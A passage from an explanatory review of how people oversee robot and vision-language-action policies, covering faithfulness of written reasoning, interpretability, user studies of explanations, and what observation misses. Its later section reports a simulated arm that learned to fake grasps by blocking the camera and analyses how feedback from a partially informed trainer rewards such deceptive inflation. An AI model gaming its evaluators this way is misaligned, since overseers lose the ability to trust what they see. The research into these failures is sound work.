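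The 2.5 million recorded steps were too many to describe by hand, so Zawalski and colleagues generated the text automatically over seven days. One model described the scene, another located the objects, and a program worked out the direction from how the arm had moved. Google's language model Gemini then wrote a plan and brief reasons that fitted the instruction and the movements. The reasons in the training data are therefore reconstructions based on what the arm had done, not records of why the people steering it moved it that way.

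On a WidowX arm, success rose from 44% to 66% with the usual camera angle and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. The text also helped diagnose failures. When the arm reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, the text showed that the model had labelled the hammer "screwdriver". Zawalski and colleagues caution that a model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found text and actions often agreed closely.

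A person could correct the robot by changing its written reasoning. On three of the hardest tasks, an operator could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot used the new text for the next five steps. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%. Two models without written reasoning gained less from the same kind of help, given as a revised instruction. The correction did not change the network's weights, so the robot could make the same mistake in a later attempt.

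Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) also writes its reasoning in ordinary language between movements. A separate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, plans the whole task and passes it on in steps. Google DeepMind reports that writing before acting improves performance on multi-step tasks, and presents the text as a way for users to understand the robot's behaviour.

Better performance doesn't make the text faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's decisions and faithful if it reflects the process that produces them. Their strictest definition requires the observation o to influence the action a only through the written reasoning z:

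P(a | z, o) = P(a | z)

If a car's actions depend entirely on its written decision, then overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must make it turn right, even if its cameras show a straight road. A robot arm could hardly meet this condition in full, because a sentence about a cup doesn't contain the exact finger positions for grasping it. In practice, the question is which parts of the action depend on the text.

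### Does the text cause the action?

Researchers can test this by changing only the text and keeping everything else the same. Two 2026 papers report such tests on DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short description and plan before each set of ten actions. Their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated tabletop tasks set in the same scene. The camera image fits any of the ten goals, so only language specifies which one the robot should pursue. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning text or both.

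| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | The model's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

Inserting the correct text raised success by 48 percentage points and improved results on all ten tasks, so the text clearly influenced the actions. It didn't fully control them, since success stayed 38 points below the normal level. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. Because the text influences the actions, anyone who can edit it can also misdirect the robot.

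Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tried to fix errors in the text as the model wrote it. Their system, TRUST, is a separate network that sees the same images and the text so far, and predicts whether the finished text will be correct. When the prediction is poor, TRUST changes the probability p(w) of each likely next word:

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(β g(w))

Here g(w) is TRUST's score for the text if it continues with word w, and β sets how strongly the score counts. Suppose the model is about to describe an open drawer and gives "closed" a probability of 0.7 and "open" 0.3. If "open" scores 0.2 higher and β is 10, the probability of "open" rises to 0.76.

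TRUST raised the share of correct statements from 69% to 90% when the statements were about whether the gripper was holding something, as judged by another AI model. For statements about what to do next, the share rose from 69% to 86%. Yet the robot's success rate over 1,509 simulated attempts hardly changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a further test of 100 attempts, success was 86% with the original text, 89% with accurate text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. None of these differences was statistically significant.

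Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's text with how the gripper's fingers moved. After the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved the stated way 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time and otherwise stayed within 2 mm of their starting position. Some of this stillness is consistent with the text, because an arm on its way to a pot doesn't need to close its fingers yet. The movements in the opposite direction are harder to explain. After the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

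The two papers are easier to reconcile because they changed different parts of the text. Trinh and colleagues changed the object named in the text, in a scene where only language identified the goal. On three other groups of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, replacing the names lowered the success rate by only 3 to 6 points, which a test of 100 attempts could easily miss. TRUST mainly corrected statements about the grip and the next action, since the model already named objects correctly 94% of the time. DeepThinkVLA's text therefore seems to help determine which object the robot goes for when the scene leaves that open. It seems to have little to do with when the fingers close, so a supervisor who reads "now holding the pot" should still check the gripper.

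The results for driving were better. With Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes its reasoning before it acts, TRUST reduced collisions from 46 to 32 in 300 difficult simulated drives. Only the text differed between the two sets of drives, so the text must have affected the driving. Karnik and colleagues also report that the model wrote more than twice as many statements about braking and that the total slowdown after those statements grew from 8.4 to 24 m/s. If those totals cover all 6,066 statements, the average slowdown was only about 0.004 m/s. The collision figures are therefore better evidence.

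### Training for consistent text

Training can make the text and the action agree more often. Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio that checks five links in a driving model's reasoning, such as whether the description fits the camera image and whether the planned path fits the stated reason. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for consistent reasoning as well as accurate driving. On recordings from Germany, the share of fully consistent cases rose to 61%, compared with 43% for a model trained on driving accuracy alone, while the error in the predicted path grew by about 4%.

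They also edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded for the right reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. These numbers are too small to establish an improvement. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to the cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

Inconsistent text proves that something is wrong, but Foutter and colleagues point out that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the text is faithful. A network could select its action in some other way and generate an explanation that fits.

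*Do What You Say* (2025) keeps the written plan fixed and, at run time, chooses from several candidate movements one that would carry it out. This could make the plan a better forecast of what the robot will do next, which would help a supervisor decide whether to stop it. It wouldn't show why the network wrote that plan.

### Reading and steering activations

Researchers can also look inside the network at its activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a camera image into movement. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce the output.

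*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the fact that these models began as language models. In each layer, a set of units known as the feedforward part adds up fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) w_i

Here x is the layer's input, w_i is unit i's vector, and f_i(x) is how strongly that unit is active. The network also has a vector for every word in its vocabulary. If w_i points in nearly the same direction as the vectors for "fast", "quick" and "rapid", the researchers label the unit as being about speed. They then test the label by raising f_i(x) while the robot is working, which is called steering, and checking whether the robot moves faster.

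The paper identifies directions for concepts such as speed and direction of movement that affected the model's actions. The researchers steered OpenVLA and π0 in simulation and on a physical UR5 arm, without retraining the models. An operator could in principle use this to slow a robot down near people.

Steering a unit tests whether its label is faithful, but a unit that affects speed may also affect other things. And a few labelled units don't explain the whole decision. Someone who knows which units make the arm faster, for example, still doesn't know whether it is reaching for the cup or just moving left.

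Information can also be present in a network without guiding its actions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover the models' grounding, the link between words and the things they refer to, with over 99% accuracy. The paper therefore attributes the fault it investigated to a later part of the network, which produces the actions. A supervisor with such a probe could see that the network had identified the right cup, but the arm could still reach for the wrong one.

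Activation patching tests which of a model's activations affect what the robot does. Suppose a robot arm is told "pick up the red cup" in one run and "pick up the blue cup" in another. Researchers copy the activations of one layer from the blue run into the red run. If the arm now goes for the blue cup, that layer carries information that determines the choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies this method to the parts of the models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate actions, to find where they process changes in the wording of an instruction. It also cites a warning from Grant and colleagues, who studied five models and found that averaging activations over all positions in the input removed the information the robot needed to act, even though the averages could still be reconstructed accurately.

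## Experiments that compare watching with explanations

A readable explanation of a robot's decisions helps with oversight only if people who have it do better than people who just watch. Researchers can test this by showing several groups the same behaviour, giving only some groups an explanation, and asking everyone the same questions. Most of these experiments use video games, but one of the earliest used a real robot.

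### A live display of the robot's decisions

R5 is a small tracked robot that moves around looking for people. Its designers wrote its control program as six "drives" in order of priority. One drive, Detect Human, starts when the heat sensor picks up something that could be a person. The robot then moves about and flashes coloured lights to get the person to walk in front of it, which confirms the detection. Other drives make it back away from obstacles or sleep to save its battery. The software reports each step as it runs, so a screen can highlight the active drive.

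Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether this display helps people who know nothing about the robot. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video, 23 of them with the display beside the robot. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes, 27 of them with the display on. Everyone then answered open questions, such as what the robot was doing and why its lights flashed. For the video experiment, a researcher gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points without knowing which group it came from.

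| | Video only | Video and display | Live robot only | Live robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood what the robot was trying to do | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy score in both experiments, and both differences were statistically significant. The maximum score in the video experiment was 6 because the researchers dropped one of the four questions as ambiguous. They reworded that question and counted it in the live experiment, which should raise the maximum to 8, although the paper still gives 6.

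People judged their own understanding poorly. Of those who saw only the video, 68% said they understood the robot's objective, but the video-only group as a whole averaged less than a third of the available points.

Some of the improvement may have come from viewers reading the answers off the screen. They could see the label "Detect Human" light up while the robot's lights flashed, and one question was why the lights flashed. Asking what the robot would do if it met a dog would have been a harder test. (It would probably treat the dog as a person, since it detects only heat.) But the labels didn't make every answer obvious. The Sleep drive lit up on the screen whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, yet only six of the 55 visitors could explain those pauses.

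The video experiment is better known from Wortham's popular article on the World Economic Forum's website, *What's that robot thinking?* He writes that people who saw only the video thought the robot wanted to throw something into a bucket or complete an abstract picture in the room. *What Does the Robot Think?* (2016), the workshop paper in which the same three researchers first reported the experiment, attributes remarks about the bucket and the picture to people who had seen the display. Both groups may have made such remarks. If so, people with science and engineering degrees were inventing purposes for the robot while its real priorities were on the screen. Wortham also describes the group that saw the display as twice as sure that the robot was thinking. The share who thought so was 65% in that group and 36% in the other, and the live experiment found no significant difference.

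In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its choices aloud instead of displaying them, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the screen did. Like visitors, designers need help. In *Robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report that designers have trouble working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them.

R5's display was possible because people had written its program as a list of named priorities. A neural network has no such list, so researchers have to derive an explanation from its inputs and outputs or train the network differently.

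### Saliency maps and reward bars

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image that a policy receives. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the map marks the pixels that matter most for the decision. One way to make one is to change part of the input and measure how much the network's output changes:

saliency = |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Here s′ is the altered state. Suppose a network values "close the gripper" at 8. If erasing the cup from the image lowers this to 3, the cup has a saliency of 5. If erasing a spoon lowers it to 7.9, the spoon has a saliency of 0.1. The map would show the cup brightly and the spoon hardly at all. It wouldn't show whether the network moves the arm towards the cup or away from it.

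Reward decomposition shows what the policy stands to gain or lose. Engineers split the reward into named parts and train a separate estimate for each part c. The estimates add up to the usual action value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup. Moving fast is worth 6 for saving time and −4 for spills, a total of 2. Moving slowly is worth 3 for time and −0.5 for spills, a total of 2.5. The totals show only that the arm will move slowly, but a bar chart of the parts shows that this is because of the penalty for spills.

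Anderson, Dodge and colleagues compared these two kinds of explanation in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and weren't studying computer science. The participants watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose one of four parts of a map to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack and then saw what the program did. One group saw nothing more, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw both. At the end, everyone described how the program made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of the program's main principles.

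Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. Each explanation might still help on its own, because an experiment with about 30 people per group could easily miss a moderate effect. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps showed no significant difference (p = 0.086).

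The explanations didn't generally improve predictions. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. At two others, the program attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three more, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. One person without explanations correctly predicted an attack by assuming that the program would pick the enemy in the poorest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen.

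Participants saw the explanation of each decision only after predicting it, which made the test demanding. If they had seen the reward bars first, they could have added them up and picked the action with the highest total. Instead, they had to work out general rules from earlier decisions, as a supervisor would if her robot's explanations came only after it had acted.

The reward bars also exposed a fault. During training, the program sometimes attacked at random, which could hurt its allies. Its learning algorithm, SARSA, includes the penalties from such random actions in its value estimates. The random attacks stopped once training ended, and the program then seemed to attack allies only when it had no alternative. But its estimates for many attacks on enemies still included large penalties for harming allies. Eight participants mentioned this, all of whom had seen the reward bars. Nobody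 had asked participants to look for faults, so this count is weak evidence of how many could have found this one if they had tried.

### Adding explanations to behaviour summaries

A behaviour summary shows what a policy does in several situations but doesn't explain why, so it might help to add explanations of individual decisions, which don't show how the policy behaves elsewhere. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which some of the same researchers added saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS summaries of Pac-Man programs. The maps contributed little. Septon and colleagues suggest that people struggled to tell how a highlighted object affected the decision, and that details on a map are hard to make out in a moving video.

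The researchers therefore replaced the maps with reward bars and the videos with still images. In one study, 127 people judged programs that drove on a motorway; in another, 159 judged programs that played Pac-Man. The programs had different priorities. One driving program, for example, earned a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the program prioritised, or whether it gave both equal priority.

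Each study had four groups. Two saw situations that HIGHLIGHTS had picked because the choice of action mattered, and two saw situations picked at random. One group in each pair also saw reward bars.

Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS improved it in Pac-Man but not in the driving study, and adding HIGHLIGHTS to the reward bars made no significant difference overall. The combination may have helped when two priorities were close. For the driving program with rewards of 8 and 5, the success rates were:

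| Situations shown | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 18% | 44% |
| Picked by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The difference between 44% and 55% could easily be chance, since the margins of error overlap widely.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited reward bars unusually well. Participants had to judge which rewards mattered most to the program, and the bars displayed the program's estimates of those rewards. Participants could compare the bars' heights without understanding anything about the driving. The bars also weren't the only difference between the groups, because those with bars saw stills while the others saw videos.

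Reward bars also work only if engineers have split the reward into meaningful parts, such as speed and safety, before training. But a policy that only imitates demonstrations has no reward to split, and a reward model trained on a person's choices between clips normally produces a single number.

### Images that would have changed the action

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have led to a different action. When a warehouse robot takes a detour, for example, the explanation might be that it would have gone straight if no worker had been in the way.

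For policies that work from images, software can generate a picture of the altered situation. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, sort recorded game images by the action the policy chose, then train a network G to convert images from one group into another. It works like software that turns a horse in a photo into a zebra but leaves the field alone. Training rewards images that look realistic and belong to the desired action's group. To discourage unnecessary changes, it also penalises the network if converting an image and converting it back doesn't restore the original:

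L_rec = ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖

Here s is the original image, a is the action the policy chose and a′ is the alternative. If G adds a tree to the background on the way to a′ and doesn't remove it on the way back, the loss increases.

In the user study, participants saw five important situations for each of three Pac-Man programs. Thirty saw only the situations and the chosen actions, 28 also saw counterfactual images from an older method, and 23 also saw counterfactual images from the new method. They chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to each program's strategy. For each program, they got a point if they picked the right object and no wrong one, and picking Pac-Man himself didn't count either way. The average scores out of 3 were 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one, which was significantly better than both others.

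The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactual images, rushed, or gave nonsensical answers. Of the 30 people recruited for each group, they excluded seven from the group with the new images and none from the group without any. The check that people had looked at the images couldn't apply to the group that had none, so it may have left more attentive participants in the group with the new images.

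The images were often wrong. In a separate test on the three Pac-Man programs, between 46% and 59% of the new method's images led to the intended action. An image that changes the right object by the wrong amount can still reveal which object matters. But the method's images would often mislead a supervisor who used them to predict what a robot would do in the altered situation.

Better understanding also didn't help people choose between programs. Participants chose which of two programs they would want to play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Those who had seen counterfactuals did no better than the others. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice takes knowledge of the game as well as of the program. A program that takes risks to hunt blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, though people often assume that surviving longer means scoring more.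 Someone choosing between two robot arms has the same difficulty, because knowing that one arm responds mainly to a cup's handle doesn't tell her which arm will break fewer cups.

### Why 37%, 50% and 60% don't rank the methods

Huber and colleagues compare their result with those of the two earlier studies. They report that people achieved 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactual images and 60% with reward decomposition. These scores come from different tests, so they are not a ranking of the three methods.

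One difference is how well people could do by guessing. In Septon and colleagues' test, each question had three possible answers, so a guess was right a third of the time. In the counterfactual study, someone who picked one object at random from the five other than Pac-Man would be right a fifth of the time. A common correction for guessing is:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This correction lowers the score for reward decomposition from 60% to 0.40 and the score for counterfactuals from 50% to 0.38, so the gap almost disappears. But the average for counterfactuals, 1.65 points out of 3, is 55%, not 50%. That gives a corrected score of 0.44, which is higher than the score for reward decomposition.

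The correction doesn't make the tests equivalent. People ranked rewards in one and picked out objects in the other, and the two tests used different sets of programs. The saliency study also laid its maps over videos, while the other two explained still images. To rank the methods, researchers would have to give each one to a comparable group of people, with the same programs and questions.

### Predicting the next move

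Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, measured prediction instead. Their software trains an extra network alongside the policy for each source of reward. The extra network estimates how strongly that source affects each state and action:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max_a′ U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward or penalty from source c. Because the formula uses the absolute value of r_c, U_c is high near a dangerous object as well as near a goal. The software compares these estimates along the program's route with those along the route the user expected. It then writes a sentence saying, for example, that the other route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles.

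In the experiment, 81 people watched a program cross a grid to a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. They first guessed the program's route, and the researchers chose the dangerous shape after each guess so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw the correct route and, in most groups, an explanation. After that, they made two more predictions.

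| What people saw after each attempt | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| The route and a written explanation | 86% |
| The route and the average action values | 67% |
| The route and a heat map of state values | 63% |
| The route only | 55% |

The written explanation was significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two kinds. More than half of the people who only watched got both predictions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The one hidden fact they had to discover was which shape was dangerous, which the written explanation stated, and the program's route gave them a good clue.

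It could have named the wrong one, because the extra networks don't control the program. When the researchers used them to predict the program's actions, the predictions were right 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one source of reward had a strong influence.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) compares ways for people to practise after they watch demonstrations of a robot's behaviour. One group practises predicting what the robot will do in a new environment, while the other two practise with explanations or with examples that contain errors. The study measures how well people can then predict the policy, so it too does not show whether they would recognise a faulty one.

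### Finding faults and correcting them

Huber and colleagues describe an earlier counterfactual study by Olson and others that did test whether people could identify a faulty program. Participants had to tell a normal Space Invaders program from one that couldn't see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. Counterfactual images helped because the cannon stayed the same in the faulty program's images while other objects changed.

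A supervisor usually has a harder task, because she has only one robot and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. The formal-specification study came closer to this situation, and its participants often approved specifications that allowed the robot's team to lose.

Two 2026 papers with physical robots deal with faults and corrections more directly. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) concerns a robot whose model of the world may differ from its user's. If the user asks for a mug that is missing from the robot's model, the software should explain this and suggest a movement to help find it. An explanation like this might have helped Knox avoid some of his failed sessions with Nexi. The paper tests whether the explanations and suggestions are correct, but not whether they help people find faults sooner.

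*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares watching with explanation on a real Franka arm. The arm has to move a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people, but it may not have learned all four requirements. The robot asks each participant for new demonstrations in three ways: with no further information, after carrying out the movement it has learned, or with an explanation of which features it needs help with. The study measures how well people correct the robot by comparing how informative their demonstrations are.

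The participants knew all four requirements and heard them again before each condition, so those who only watched could check the robot's behaviour against them. An ordinary user without such a list might depend more on the explanation. The explanation is also limited, because the software can generate questions only about features it already represents. If it has no feature for the cup's position, it can't request help with an arm that always reaches to the left.

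Experiments need to measure correction separately because extra information can also make teaching worse. TAMER trainers who saw their program's uncertainty taught it less well.

The table sorts this section's experiments by the ability they measured.

| Ability | Experiments | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Wortham and colleagues; Wortham and Rogers; Anderson and colleagues; Septon and colleagues; Huber and colleagues | Described what the robot or program was doing, ranked its priorities, or picked the object that mattered most to it |
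| Predict | Anderson and colleagues; Alabdulkarim and colleagues; *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* | Said what the robot or program would do next |
| Detect faults | Olson and others, as described by Huber and colleagues | Told a faulty program from a normal one |
| Correct | *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Gave the robot new demonstrations |
| Stop | None | |

Explanations are most likely to harm a person's ability to stop a robot, because they take time to read. Anderson and colleagues gave participants eight minutes for most decisions, but the group with both explanations still ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. A person standing next to a robot arm may have less than a second to press the stop button, and she may press it too late if she is looking at a chart.

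## What watching cannot reveal

An observer can misjudge a robot even if she keeps her eyes on it and has no chart to distract her. Something important may be out of her view, the behaviour she sees may fit more than one policy, or her attention may lapse just before the robot makes a mistake.

### A grasp seen from one side

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the comparison method that Christiano and colleagues developed, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged its attempts from video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

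Suppose policy A grasps the object in 60% of its attempts, and only those attempts look right. Policy B never grasps it, but 90% of its attempts look right. A trainer compares one clip from each policy. Only B's clip looks right in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and only A's does in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. When only one clip looks right, she picks it, so she chooses B in six out of seven of those pairs. Collecting more answers only increases the algorithm's confidence that B is better.

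Now engineers add a second camera at the side, which shows the gap between B's hand and the object. None of B's attempts look right any more, so A wins whenever the clips differ.

### Feedback on what the trainer believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when a trainer sees only part of the scene. In their model, a sequence of states s produces an observation o(s), such as a video clip. The trainer has a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that sequence s′ lies behind what she saw. She values the clip at the return she expects:

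G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

G is the true return, the discounted total of the rewards the human evaluator would give if she saw everything. She chooses between clips much as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but based on G_obs, the return she judges from what she does see. An algorithm that assumes she sees everything will learn G_obs and train the policy to maximise it.

The main theorem compares the policy that is best under G_obs with the truly best policy. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the policy sees the whole state, and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, the policy that is best under G_obs must show at least one of two faults.

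One fault is *deceptive inflation*, in which one policy scores higher than another under G_obs and the trainer overestimates it more. If the trainer believes every apparent grasp is real and worth 1, she overestimates policy B by 0.9 per attempt and doesn't overestimate policy A. The definition doesn't require the policy to intend to deceive her. Scepticism wouldn't help her. If she thinks only half of apparent grasps are real, A's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and B's from 0.9 to 0.45, so B still scores higher.

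The other fault is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real reward to make the trainer underestimate its performance less. Suppose a different arm always grasps the object, but the same sceptical trainer values each grasp at 0.5 instead of 1. If the arm turns the object in front of the camera after each grasp, she can see that the grasp is real. The extra time lowers the true value of the attempt to 0.8, but she now values it at 0.8 too. Training on her feedback therefore favours turning the object, even though this reduces the real reward.

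Engineers could try to correct for the trainer's limited view. Lang and colleagues prove that even if the engineers knew her beliefs exactly, her answers might not reveal what she wants. Suppose she thinks that half of apparent grasps are real. If real grasps are worth 1 to her and fake ones 0, an apparent grasp is worth 0.5. It would also be worth 0.5 if fake grasps were worth 1 and real ones 0. Unless some clips let her tell real and fake grasps apart, no number of answers will show which she prefers. In general, her answers determine G up to a constant and an element of

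ker B ∩ im Γ

where ker B contains the changes to the return that leave all her expectations the same, and im Γ contains the returns that some reward function could produce. If only zero lies in both sets, her answers determine G up to a constant, and small errors in the engineers' model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators and a software assistant that could hide its error messages. The correction found the best policy in three of four cases, although they attributed one of the three to luck, while the standard method found it in none. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea by assigning feedback to the behaviour that the evaluator believes she saw. If she rated an apparent grasp "good", her rating would then count as praise for a real grasp.

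Letting the trainer see more is usually simpler. A second camera would expose policy B, as would a force sensor in the fingers or a rule that the arm must lift the object before an attempt counts. Where showing everything is impractical, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information with many based on partial information. For a task as easy to check as grasping, these measures largely answer the objection. They work less well when the damage is hidden or comes later, as when a robot puts away a cup it has cracked. Somebody also has to choose the extra checks, and training can still reward a policy for exploiting whatever the checks leave out.

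### The same behaviour for different reasons

Even a complete view of the scene doesn't reveal why a robot acts as it does. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

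On the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" produce the same moves. An observer can compare the two explanations using Bayes' rule:

P(coin | moves) / P(right | moves) = [P(moves | coin) / P(moves | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

The fraction in the first square brackets is 1, so the moves give her no evidence about which explanation is correct, however many levels she watches. She would learn more from one level in which the coin is somewhere else.

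The correct goal can also be ambiguous. In another of the group's experiments, a program learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and nothing in its training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Robots make similar mistakes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the vision-language-action model π0 on a real arm with two instructions, each shown from a different camera position. When they swapped the positions, the model often did the task it had learned from that position instead of the one it was given. It succeeded 20% of the time with the swapped positions. Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions, raised this to 75%.

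In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a close counterpart to the arm that always reaches to the left. They trained two policies for a UR5e arm on 400 demonstrations each. One policy's demonstrations all used a single arrangement of the objects. The other's used four arrangements that required different movements for the same instruction, and its training paired examples from different arrangements.

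| Test on the real arm | Trained on one arrangement | Trained on four arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Changed object attribute | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Positions absent from all training arrangements | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Someone who saw only the first three tests would have had no good reason to prefer the second policy, and might have chosen the first for its perfect score in familiar positions. Rewording the instruction varies the tests, but a robot can still pass them by making its usual movement. Chen and colleagues distinguish such changes from *counterfactual* ones, which require a different action.

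A robot that is doing the wrong thing can look competent. Chen and colleagues tested the model π0.5 on altered tasks in 381 simulated trials. It followed a behaviour from its training in 69% of them, and its movement lost all coherence in only 4%. It also adjusted its movements to what it saw. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm followed the object now in the familiar place, not the one named in the instruction. An observer who nudged that object and saw the hand follow could easily conclude that the robot had understood the instruction.

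*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures on a modified version of a popular simulated benchmark. Models that succeeded in over 90% of the standard tests mostly failed when objects were moved, and one still closed its gripper where a bottle normally stood after the researchers removed it. Some models also seemed to ignore instructions, even when these were gibberish. Chen and colleagues later corrected how the benchmark passes instructions to the models, so the language results may be less reliable than those about moved objects. But *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a separate test suite, also found that models kept performing the original task when the instruction named a different object.

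### How many tests are enough?

The natural remedy is to vary the situation in training and in testing. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that random variation isn't always enough, because a policy can do well on average while failing in a few unusual situations. If the coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of levels, a policy that always goes right may collect almost all the available reward. The paper proposes minimising worst-case *regret*, where regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for that situation. The policy that always goes right loses the whole reward whenever the coin is out of its path, so its worst-case regret is as large as possible. In simple grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust than random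 variation.

Testing for rare failures takes a great many runs. If a robot fails in a fraction p of its runs, it passes N independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To be 90% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough consecutive passes to bring this probability down to 0.1:

N = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 5%, N is about 45, the figure *CORE-RL* (2026) gives for certifying policies whose workings the tester can't see. If the robot fails once during the tests, the total rises to 77. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 2,302 runs without a failure, or 38 hours at a minute each. Ruling out one in a million takes 2.3 million runs, or more than four years of continuous testing.

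These numbers also apply only if the tests resemble the robot's later work. An arm that always reaches to the left could pass all 2,302 tests with the cup on the left and fail the first time somebody puts it on the right. A tester who suspects this can easily check by moving the cup.

Software can help a tester choose useful tests. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests near the *failure boundary*, where a policy succeeds half the time. If an arm can pick up a cup at one end of a 64 cm shelf but not at the other, a tester can find the boundary to within a centimetre in six tests by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining stretch. Testing every centimetre would take more than sixty. In practice she needs more than six, because the robot's results near the boundary vary from run to run. She will also find this boundary only if she has chosen to vary the cup's position.

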